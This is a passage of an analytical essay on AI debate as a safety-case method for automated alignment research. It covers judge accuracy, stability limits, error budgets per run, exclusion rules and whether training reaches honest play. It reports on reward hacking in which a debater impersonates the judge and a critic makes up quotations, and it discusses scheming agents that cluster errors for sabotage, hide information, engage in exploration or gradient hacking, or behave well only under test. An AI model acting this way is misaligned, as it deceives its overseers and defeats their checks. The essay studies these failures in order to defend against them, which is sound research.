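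Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. They left this open, but a developer can test its own judges. It could prepare some sets of three experiments that share a dataset and others that share nothing important, and ask the judges to tell them apart. If the judges can't, the developer will need records of how the evidence was produced.

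### Whether judges are accurate on the final subclaims

Debaters can steer a debate towards the kinds of claim that judges get wrong, so high average accuracy is not enough. The developer should have a model search for such claims, using questions with known answers, and report the judges' accuracy on those claims and on a random sample.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the forum post, asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could choose their tone. Bob could try to predict the biased human answers, but these may contradict one another, so Alice could catch him either disagreeing with the human or contradicting himself. Irving replied that such systematic bias can make even the full debate tree unsafe, although some protocols might resist some kinds of error. He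 gave the example that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which matters if companies use debate to automate safety research.

A developer can test for this bias by wording the same claim in two ways. All judges see the same evidence, but some are given the claim "the method removes the backdoor" and others "the backdoor survives the method". If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with the claim they were given, the wording is affecting the verdict.

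Adding judges corrects random errors but not shared ones. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same 10% of claims, the majority verdict is right only 90% of the time. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the developer can also compare their verdicts with known answers.

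How much of an argument the judge sees also matters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person checks an argument piece by piece and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Smaller checks are easier to carry out, and each additional one makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If a person checks each of thirty correct steps with 99% accuracy, the whole argument passes only 74% of the time.

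Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Judges in a debate rule on one final subclaim, so their errors don't accumulate in the same way, but they too may lack the context they need to understand it. The developer should test judges on isolated subclaims with no more context than they will have in training.

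Running this test first makes sense because the others all depend on someone knowing which subclaims are true. Guan and Hou used commercial language models as judges and took a majority vote over several checks, but the rewards were still only weakly related to correctness. They recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable before training anything.

### Three research questions

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. Suppose a paper reports twelve ablations, and the question is whether most of them support its main finding. If nine do, three of those nine reports would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so *ρ* is 9/3 = 3. If eleven do, five would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 11/5 = 2.2. If seven do, one would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 7/1 = 7.

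The same question can therefore qualify for one paper and fail for another. The developer won't know the margin before asking, but it can set a limit on *ρ* and apply it to Alice's answers, as FBS debate does. FBS debate also suits this question because twelve subclaims in one round would be far too many for the prover-estimator theorem. With a limit of 3 and a single round, a false answer has at least a one-in-three chance of losing each debate, so eight debates expose it with 95% confidence.

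The model should be able to answer the subclaims if the developer has defined "support", for instance as a fall in accuracy of at least two points when the part is removed. Without a definition, the judges would have to decide borderline cases by taste. If all twelve ablations used one evaluation script, the script's correctness becomes a thirteenth subclaim and *ρ* rises from 3 to 4. This question probably qualifies if the margin is wide and someone can check the script.

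Suppose the question is whether a 30-step proof is correct. All 30 steps have to hold, so *ρ* is 30 and prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/900. Arranging the steps in five groups of six raises this only to 1/216. The question therefore fails on stability, even if the model understands every step and the judges are good at checking them. Barnes took the 2025 definition of stability to exclude such proofs. The corrected definition includes them, but the guaranteed reward is so low that there is little reason to prefer debate to a proof checker.

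If the proof is wrong, Alice only has to name a false step. Her argument then has one subclaim, and *ρ* is 1. The question therefore qualifies only when the proof is wrong. A developer who sampled only flawed proofs would get a misleadingly good result, and training on such a sample would reward finding faults much more than confirming that a proof is sound. The sample should contain sound and flawed proofs in about the proportions that staff will encounter.

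Which experiment to run next might be the most valuable of the three questions, and it is the hardest to qualify. Jacob Pfau gave it in the forum discussion as an example of the looser questions that debate's practical value depends on. To fit the protocol, it must first become a yes-or-no question, such as whether experiment A would be more informative than experiment B. The model can support its answer with claims that people can check, about cost and about whether anyone has already run either experiment. But the answer probably also depends on whether A would distinguish between two hypotheses, and one wrong guess about that could reverse the choice.

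The remaining tests are no easier to pass. The model may have a good sense of which experiments work without being able to say which of its reasons are sound. Those reasons may all come from one general view of the field, in which case they are not independent. Experts often disagree about such choices, and nobody knows the answer until someone has run both experiments.

Pfau proposed a dataset of "proof advice" problems to find out how often stable arguments exist for questions like this. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof that uses unusual techniques, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, which is a kind of research taste. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would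 look like here.

The dataset would have the advantage of known answers. But a textbook author's choice of proof is a rough stand-in for a good research decision, and success on the dataset might not carry over to choosing experiments. A developer could also test the model on pairs of experiments that its own staff have already run, asking which was more informative. The results would have to be unpublished, because otherwise the model might have learned them in training. Until tests like these give good results, the narrower questions about cost and earlier work are better candidates for the scope than the question of which experiment to choose.

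### The debate experiments of 2026

Barnes argued in the forum discussion that debate experiments should meet a high standard, such as "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". The usual alternative is to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing such a margin takes many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Irving agreed, and said that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscation. A safety case needs something close to Barnes's standard, because a method can improve significantly on a baseline and still make too many errors.

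Three experiments published in 2026 give a much better picture of short debates, though none used deep recursion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak model mark a stronger model's answers. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone, using 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of models.

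The judges were scored with macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, tending instead to summarize the critic's opinion.

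Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. But their advice to compare the critic with the judge before relying on debate is easy to follow, and a developer could add this comparison to the test of judge accuracy.

This experiment couldn't have distinguished obfuscation from ordinary error. It had no recursion, and nobody trained the debaters to win, so they had no chance to learn to hide flaws. When the critic approved a wrong solution, the results don't show whether it suspected a flaw it couldn't find or noticed nothing. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol.

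*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), released in August by a Google DeepMind team, reports results from debaters that do train to win. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts determine another model's rewards. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge decided, and he gained whatever Alice lost.

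When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. Adding Bob kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

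The result depended on strict rules. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate. The team thinks debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues report that in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

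These debates had one or two turns after the solution and no recursion. The known answers would reveal whether wrong solutions were winning, but not whether obfuscation was the reason. In a side experiment that comes closer to the problem, the team used the correct answers to train Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were right, and he learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The physics debaters had similar trouble showing what they knew, but the team suspects that this judge was too hard to sway or too noisy, so the result is not clear evidence of obfuscation.

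Both of these experiments used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared AI judges with human ones. The 507 human participants, recruited online and spread across several experiments, answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

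The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started lower, and some of its gain might not be due to the arguments, because guessing again would have moved its accuracy towards 50%.

When the researchers combined judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy after debate rose to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges. Group discussion did not improve it further. In a pooled sample of judges, only about 28% were at least 85% confident, and they were right 75% of the time, which is well short of very high reliability.

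The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate than small ones.

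These debates were also short, and the judge read each one in full. The experiment could not have detected obfuscation, because there was no tree of subclaims in which a flaw could go unnoticed. It is more relevant to the test of judge accuracy, because a model would stand in for human judges during training, and Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges can respond to the same kind of debate in opposite ways. A developer therefore has to compare the simulated judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the final subclaims, including those about which people tend to start with a false belief.

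## Handling excluded questions and counting the errors that remain

Staff will still want to ask which experiment to run next, even if that question fails every test for a stable argument. Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate to return no answer in such cases, which would make the system less useful but no less safe. However, the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues published does not allow this. Alice has to open with yes or no, and no later step withholds her answer, so a developer who wants the system to return no answer has to add a rule for it.

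### Rules for refusing a single question

The theorem ensures that false answers earn Alice almost nothing on average, but on an unstable question a true answer may earn her just as little. In the earlier example of a correct argument that needs all three subclaims at every split, Bob could limit an honest Alice's average earnings to 1/81. Training then gives her little reason to prefer the true answer, and if she guesses, she will be wrong about half the time.

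Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded, but this doesn't show which answers are bad. If honest play earns Alice 0.132 per debate, and she earns nothing on 30 questions in a thousand, her average falls to 0.128. The developer might notice the drop but wouldn't know which 30 answers to withhold.

One possible rule is to debate the same question many times and withhold the answer if Alice's average payoff is too low. This can take many debates. If her payoff typically varies by about 0.5 between debates, distinguishing an average of 0.132 from zero takes about 60 debates. With *ρ* at 3 and a depth of four, the average payoff for honest play is only 1/243, and the same test takes about 60,000 debates. The rule also fails to exclude any question on which Alice has learned to exploit a gap in Bob's knowledge, because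 her false answer gets a good payoff.

A rule that takes fewer resources is to release Alice's answer only if Bob's opening probability for it is at least 95%. The Bob in the soundness proof gives opening probabilities so close to the truth, on average, that no more than about 5% of the released answers should be wrong. But that Bob is a mathematical construction, and a trained Bob earns his reward by beating Alice. On an unstable question, he can do that by giving a true answer too low a probability. This particular error would cause the answer to be withheld, as Buhl and colleagues hoped, but no experiment seems to have shown that trained estimators behave this way.

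FBS debate comes closer to having a built-in way to refuse a question. Bob calculates *ρ* for Alice's answers, and Alice loses if *ρ* is above the limit, so the company could treat that loss as "no answer". The rule only works for arguments with a clear structure, because both debaters have to know how the subclaims combine.

The developer could also give Alice a small fixed reward for declining to answer. If honest play yields 0.132 and declining yields 0.1, answering is the better choice only when she is at least 76% likely to be right. She would also decline the fragile question above, where her expected reward for answering is only about 0.012. No published theorem covers this version of the game. It also lets Alice choose which questions to leave out, so a system with a hidden objective could decline exactly those whose answers would interfere with that objective.

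### Who decides what to exclude

Bob shouldn't decide either, because he would gain by excluding any question on which he expected to lose. The judge sees too little of the argument to decide. Asking judges more questions may not help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post about the 2025 version of the protocol, points out that judges' answers can't establish whether pieces of evidence are independent.

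That leaves the developer's staff, who can use the tests for membership to decide which types of question to exclude before the agent answers. The researchers who want the answer should not have the final say. When a question is excluded, the company should withhold the agent's answer rather than just label it unreliable, because people may still act on a plausible answer. The researchers can work on the question themselves or ask the agent about parts of it that are in scope.

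This arrangement works for questions that staff send to the agent, but many more come up while the agent is working. Buhl and colleagues propose a debate about every action, on a question such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" Answering it takes much the same judgement as choosing an experiment, and it might come up hundreds of times in one run. The agent can't stay silent, because it has to do something next, even if it only stops work. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as a single action.

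The final check on the agent's paper has a similar problem. One proposed question is whether the paper contains any untrue claims. A single false claim changes the answer, so if the paper makes 40 claims, "none" has a *ρ* of 40 and a one-round debate guarantees an honest Alice only 1/1,600. The company uses the paper only if it passes every debate, so one mistaken result is enough to keep a sound paper from being used. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time, it passes ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

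### How few excluded questions the theorem allows

Some excluded questions will get through, and the theorem about equilibria allows very few of them. The limit given earlier for 95% accuracy is one case of a general formula. The error rate stays below 5*ε* if unstable and unprovable questions each make up at most *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the total. With *ε* at 1% and a depth *d* of four, each type can make up at most about 13 in 10,000 questions when *ρ* is 1.5, and 4 in 100,000 when *ρ* is 3.

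In the proof, excluded questions contribute 2*ε* to the error bound, the margin that Bob leaves Alice contributes *ε*, and training that stops short of an exact equilibrium contributes the remaining 2*ε*. Reducing only the number of excluded questions therefore leaves most of the error bound in place.

The limit on excluded questions is so strict because an honest Alice can lose far more on one of them than she gains on an ordinary question. When *ρ* is 3, honest play earns her 1/243 per question, but she can lose as much as 1 in the final round of a debate that goes badly. One such question in 243 could cancel her gains on the other 242, leaving no net reward for honesty.

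Alice could avoid these losses if she recognised the excluded questions. In every round she may say that Bob's probability is about right, and she neither gains nor loses by doing so. If she did this whenever a question lacked a stable, provable argument, the same proof would seem to allow 2% of all questions to lack one, whatever the value of *ρ*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the 2% figure assumes that she never misses such a question. But it suggests that teaching the model to recognise excluded questions would be worthwhile even without a rule for refusing them.

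Without that ability, even a small share of unstable questions can make the guarantee useless. Suppose *ρ* is 1.5 and 3% of questions are unstable. The theorem would then require *ε* to be about 23%, which makes the error bound 114%, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. The system might still be accurate, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the developer would need other evidence for its error rate.

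### An error budget for one run

Buhl and colleagues connect the error rate to harm by asking how many bad actions sabotage would require, and how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. They give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a run consists of 400 actions, sabotage requires 15 bad ones, and 1% of actions are wrong. The average run then has four wrong actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 58,000, even on the sketch's cautious assumption that every error does as much harm as it could.

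Suppose that 6% of the actions depend on excluded questions and the agent gets half of those wrong. That makes a further 3% of all actions wrong and raises the average number of wrong actions per run from four to 16. The chance that a run has at least 15 wrong actions rises to 64%, so most runs now contain enough errors for sabotage, even though the agent is still right 96% of the time, which might look acceptable in a test report.

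| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions in an average run | Runs with 15 or more, if errors are independent | Largest possible share of runs with 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 in 58,000 | 27% |
| 4% | 16 | 64% | 100% |
| 5% | 20 | 90% | 100% |

The last row is the error bound that the theorem gives when *ε* is 1%. A developer who met all the theorem's conditions at that level would still not have shown that this deployment was safe. Lowering the bound to 1% requires an *ε* of 0.2%, and the limit on unstable questions then falls to about 26 in 100,000 when *ρ* is 1.5 and 8 in a million when *ρ* is 3.

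The developer also won't know the error rate exactly, so Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the risk over a range of possible rates. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the rate is 1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 4%. The overall chance of 15 wrong actions in a run is then about 6.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the rate is 4%. Better evidence that few excluded questions get through would reduce this risk much more than lowering the rate on ordinary questions from 1% to 0.5%.

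The figure of 15 is uncertain too. Staff would have to estimate it by imagining how a capable system might sabotage their work, and the system may find a way that takes fewer bad actions. If ten are enough, the chance at a 1% error rate rises from 1 in 58,000 to about 1 in 130.

### Why errors may not be independent

The figure of 1 in 58,000 depends on errors occurring at random, which is doubtful. If the agent wrongly decides early in a run that a dataset is clean, its next fifty actions may all rest on that decision. Excluded questions are especially likely to produce such clusters of errors, because a run devoted to one of them could go wrong throughout while most other runs contain no errors.

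A scheming system could also concentrate its errors in the runs where they would help its plans most. The average error rate puts only a weak limit on this. If the average is four wrong actions per run, as many as 4 in every 15 runs could contain 15 wrong actions while the others contained none. If the average is 16, every run could contain at least 15.

Without assuming that errors are independent, the developer would have to show that fewer than about 4 actions in 100,000 are wrong to guarantee that no more than one run in a thousand reaches 15 wrong actions. This is far harder to support than a 1% error rate.

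The developer can learn something about clustering by counting the errors in each test run separately. If 100 test runs contain 400 errors, it matters a great deal whether each run has about four or whether ten runs have forty each. Resetting the datacentre between runs doesn't help with errors that cluster within a run. The developer should also count runs on borderline questions separately, since an average over easy and difficult work would hide them. These tests still can't rule out a system that behaves well when it recognises a test.

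### What retraining can correct

How well retraining during deployment limits the damage depends on how much harm the agent can do between updates, which happen every *k* actions.

Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) formally defines a low-stakes deployment. It measures the stakes of one decision by comparing the expected results of two possible outputs, assuming that the AI behaves well from then on. The largest possible difference is the loss per decision, written here as *L*. (The safety case sketch writes it as *ρ*, which is unrelated to stability here.) A deployment is low-stakes if *L* × *k*, the most that can go wrong before the next update, is small compared with everything at stake.

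Buhl and colleagues use this to sketch a bound on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, over *T* decisions. Leaving out constant factors, it is

*L* × *k* × √*T* + *L* × *ε′* × *T*.

The first term covers mistakes that retraining eventually corrects. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision from these mistakes shrinks over time. The second term covers the share of errors, *ε′*, that remains even when debate training works as intended. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and more frequent retraining doesn't reduce it.

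The first term can stay large for a long time. If the company retrains once per run, *k* is 400, and the bound is no better than assuming that every decision goes wrong until there have been more than 160,000 decisions, or 400 runs. If the company retrained every 20 actions, the bound would improve on that assumption after about one run. The constants could change these figures considerably, but the figures show why the sketch requires evidence that updates come often enough.

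Wrong answers to excluded questions belong in the second term. When true and false answers earn Alice almost the same reward, retraining corrects little, and the agent can keep giving wrong answers for as long as staff keep asking. A company that sees a new type of excluded question in its logs should stop the agent from working on it until someone finds a stable argument, rather than expect the next update to fix the problem.

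The bound also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. If it allows another thousand bad decisions, 15 of them could come in the next run. So a developer can't use it in place of the error budget for a single run.

### Correct answers that do harm

An error budget counts only wrong answers. A research agent often has several correct answers to choose from, and it could consistently pick the one that serves a hidden objective. Buhl and colleagues think that debates about the agent's individual actions might catch some papers that are true but misleading, but may miss a series of choices that each look harmless.

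Holland and colleagues used a mathematical example to show that a debater can convey extra information through small biases. They illustrate the problem with a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is while selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also forms a belief about its maintenance, which nobody debated.

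Their remedy lets the opponent challenge a bias that persists over many rounds, even if it is too small to challenge in any single round. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a bias about a tenth of the size detectable in one round. In their model, the information a debater conveys grows at least with the square of the bias, so a debater who stays below the new limit may need up to a hundred times as many rounds to convey the same amount. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose bias exceeds the limit wins less than 1% of the time.

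These results apply to the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements. In prover-estimator debate, Alice instead has the freedom to choose the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the possibility that debaters hide information in these subclaims as a problem for future protocols.

Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* (2025) addresses the wider problem of a system that exploits its choice among good answers. In their example, an agent gives sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. One commenter objected that this is ordinary underperformance. If people would recognise the omission once someone pointed it out, an answer that mentioned it would earn more reward, so training could correct the behaviour. The commenter thought the hard cases were problems that people couldn't recognise even after a very good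 explanation. The reply was that omissions can also be hard to explain, and that a series of steps can do harm even if people could catch any single catastrophic step.

Pfau and Irving propose another game to make the agent's choices less predictable. Bob secretly picks a test that marks some outputs as bad, and Alice then produces an output without seeing the test. Alice wins if her output passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that passes. Alice can't know which test Bob picked, so she does best by varying her outputs among the good answers, which leaves less room for a hidden objective to influence her choice.

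The proposal assumes that every harmful output has a nearby harmless one of similar visible quality. Even then, it initially aims only to limit harmful outputs to half of the total. The same commenter thought this was the wrong direction, because Bob could also pick tests that mark harmless outputs as bad, pushing a well-behaved Alice into harmful ones half the time. One of the authors replied that this need not matter in a low-stakes deployment, as long as the harmful choices don't all serve the same aim.

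That reply fits the error budget above. Suppose a run contains 40 harmful choices, spread at random over ten unrelated aims. Each aim gets about four, well short of the 15 that sabotage requires. If all 40 served one aim, they would be more than enough. The defence works only if the aims are unrelated and a few harmful choices do little damage by themselves.

The post contains no experiments. One of the authors described a test that would convince him: train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of flaws returns to normal. The commenter preferred to penalise the agent for straying too far from how a person would continue its work. The penalty would discourage strange choices directly, but the authors doubted that a company could get enough help from people who could continue an advanced research agent's work. For now, a developer should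 list harmful but correct answers as a separate risk in the safety case, because even an error rate of zero wouldn't rule them out.

### Deployments where one error is too many

The safety case fails in a high-stakes deployment, where a single bad action could be catastrophic. If errors were independent and 1% of actions were wrong, 98% of runs of 400 actions would contain at least one error. Reducing that to one run in a thousand would require an error rate of no more than one action in 400,000. The theorem could support that rate only if fewer than about one question in 15 million were unstable, even with *ρ* at 1.5 and a depth of four.

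Since retraining would come too late, the developer would also need evidence that the system didn't behave well in training just to wait for a real opportunity to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues describe two ways they might extend the argument, but are far from confident in either.

One is their idea of checking many candidate actions in advance, using debate to keep the error rate among them low. Suppose the company lets the agent act only when three separate attempts at the same decision agree. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are wrong at most once in a million decisions. If they all fail on the same decisions, the error rate is still 1%. Copies of one model facing an excluded question might well fail together, so a developer couldn't rely on repetition alone. The authors expect this approach to help with changes in behaviour during deployment,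 but not to solve the whole high-stakes problem.

They also hope that methods developed for the rest of the safety case will be useful here. For example, a technique for finding situations in which a model would behave badly could help developers build training data that resembles real deployment. The paper also suggests it is plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most severe errors, in which case the errors that remain after training would do little harm. This may be true of accidental errors, but a scheming system would look for the severe errors that people miss, so the error budget counts every error as the worst possible.

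Buhl and colleagues suggest that early systems could still do important alignment research in low-stakes conditions and so help make later, high-stakes systems safe. That research might tolerate some errors. But a company that relied on it to deploy a much more dangerous system would be making a high-stakes decision, and a single false result in an important paper could make that decision wrong.

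## Showing that training reached the honest strategy

An error budget requires an error rate, and the theorem gives one only for debaters that are close to an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, because good behaviour follows only if training gets far enough. The first main claim of their safety case is that it did.

The standard is demanding. With *ρ* at 1.5 and a depth of four, honest play earns Alice 0.132 per debate. The theorem guarantees that her errors stay below 5% only if neither debater could gain more than about 0.0013 per debate, a hundredth of the honest payoff, by changing policy. Telling an average payoff of 0.132 from zero takes about 60 debates, so detecting a difference a hundred times smaller takes over half a million. With *ρ* at 3, the number rises to over half a billion. A developer could hardly test many alternative policies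 that precisely.

### Existence, convergence and the best equilibrium

The claim is that an efficient pair of debaters exists at such an equilibrium, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to the best play overall.

The corrected theorem proves half of the first part. It shows that an efficient Bob exists for any given Alice, but it assumes an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim. The tests before training can partly establish whether a particular model can do so.

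Convergence is the easiest part to support because the developer can watch the reward curve flatten, but a flat curve is weak evidence that training reached the honest strategy. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy levelled off almost three points below the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers. A developer without those answers would have seen only the plateau. Alice may have missed better solutions, or the judge may have mistakenly stopped rewarding them, and the two problems need different remedies.

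The third part is the hardest. The fast algorithms for related games take time proportional to the size of a table of strategies. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table with one row for every possible 100-word argument would have 10^400 rows.

Besides exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues name two ways training could fail to reach the honest strategy. Ordinary optimisation may get stuck, and they have no good evidence that it won't. The model may also engage in gradient hacking, using its knowledge of the training process to steer the changes to its own weights. They set gradient hacking aside because they assume the system isn't extremely superhuman.

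### Why a proof that Bob exists doesn't help to find him

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use gradient descent to prove that a good Bob exists, but nobody can run this procedure because every step needs true answers that would take exponential computation to obtain. Every step also needs a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes the estimates from the truth, and the proof gives no quick way to find one. With three subclaims per round, a depth of four and a margin of 0.0013, the limit on the number of steps is in the hundreds of millions, before constant factors.

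Real training gives Bob much less information. In every round but the last, his reward depends on whether his own estimates agree with each other. Only the judge's verdict on the final subclaim ties his reward to the truth, and each debate reveals that verdict for just one of the 81 possible endpoints. Bob might learn good estimates from enough of these verdicts, but the theorem doesn't establish how many he needs. Buhl and colleagues list as an open question whether any reasonably fast algorithm can construct the debaters.

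Alice has a different problem, because training can't reinforce an honest argument until she tries one. Suppose that one time in ten she finds a good way to split a claim, and that an honest argument needs four good splits in a row. Then only one debate in 10,000 will contain the whole argument. The earlier estimate that a useful signal takes fewer than ten debates assumes that she already plays the honest strategy. Rewards in the early rounds may move her closer to that strategy, but nobody has shown that they are enough for her to reach it.

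### Learning what the judge will accept

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory skipped the learning problem by assuming that debaters already know how the judge will rule. In their model, two debaters face a series of questions and know only a set of rules that the judge might be following. For each question, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they hear the verdict but never learn the true answer.

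In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and Alice has two arguments to choose from. If she uses the sound one, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other, the judge believes whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which argument is sound, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until she loses. If Bob always opposes her, she finds the true answer and the sound argument after an average of 1.5 losses. If he always agrees with her, she has at least a one in four chance of settling on the false answer and the unsound argument, and she then wins every debate with them.

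It would be odd for Bob, as Alice's opponent, to agree with her, but doing so is optimal if his only aim is to minimise his losses in the worst case. In that case, Alice always has an unanswerable argument and Bob loses whatever he does, so all his strategies are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which here means the number of debates a debater lost but could have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers Alice gives is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

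That result is close to what a safety case needs, because it turns missed reward into a limit on errors. But a developer can't calculate Bob's regret from the training record, because that would require knowing which of his lost debates he could have won with a better reply.

The same failure can occur in prover-estimator debate. If Bob gives a false answer a probability of 100%, and Alice says in every round that his estimates are about right, she gets a payoff of 0.132, exactly the same as for honest play. If Bob were close to his best response, he would give the false answer a probability near zero, and she would get almost nothing. Her expected payoff therefore shows whether training has succeeded only if Bob plays this well.

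Even debaters who minimise regret can learn badly. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which two such opponents may be wrong on half of all questions, while two cooperating debaters would be wrong at most once. For cooperating debaters, they define a "debate learning dimension", the number of mistakes the best possible pair of non-random learners would make on the hardest series of questions. If this number is finite, the pair can learn the truth after a limited number of mistakes.

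One suggestion is that developers explore cooperative training. Cooperation here means that both debaters are trying to find the truth. The developer can't assume that they are, so a safety case could hardly rest on this training.

The paper also shows that wrong verdicts can cause more errors in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner's error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. In some debate problems, the number of wrong answers is proportional to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the dimension. With a dimension of five and 1% of verdicts wrong, around 5% of answers could be wrong, ignoring a constant factor. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, and this result is a reason to test that. But Lechner and colleagues trained no models and used artificial examples, so the paper doesn't show how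 common the problem is.

### Keeping Bob ahead of Alice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who plays close to his best response. If she starts using a new kind of lie, Bob has several chances to adapt before her next update can reinforce it.

This order of play also affects how a developer should look for missed reward. A new policy might earn Alice more against the current Bob but no more once he has adapted, in which case she hadn't missed any reward. The developer therefore has to retrain Bob against each alternative policy before counting what it earns, so every such test takes much more compute.

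Kenton and colleagues used a single model for both roles and trained them at once instead of in this order, splitting each batch about evenly between them. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. When the roles share weights, an update to Bob also changes Alice, so a developer who wants to follow the recommended order needs separate copies of the model.

Giving Bob more updates is also risky, because he would presumably discover tricks sooner, like the ever longer critiques he won with in the team's early runs. The advice works only if Bob can't easily fool the judge.

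### Exploration hacking and the case for ignoring motives

Exploration hacking is possible because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. If Bob never points out one kind of flaw, Alice isn't penalized for it, the reward curve levels off, and the run looks finished. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning could fail this way on sufficiently capable models.

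Buhl and colleagues would rather have an exploration guarantee than a way to detect scheming, because they find scheming hard to define. An exploration guarantee concerns how much more reward a model could earn, which is comparatively clear provided the developer mostly trusts the reward.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that unwanted behaviour can also survive reinforcement learning because of ordinary flaws in the set-up, without any strategy on the model's part. An exploration guarantee would cover such cases, which a search for bad intentions would miss.

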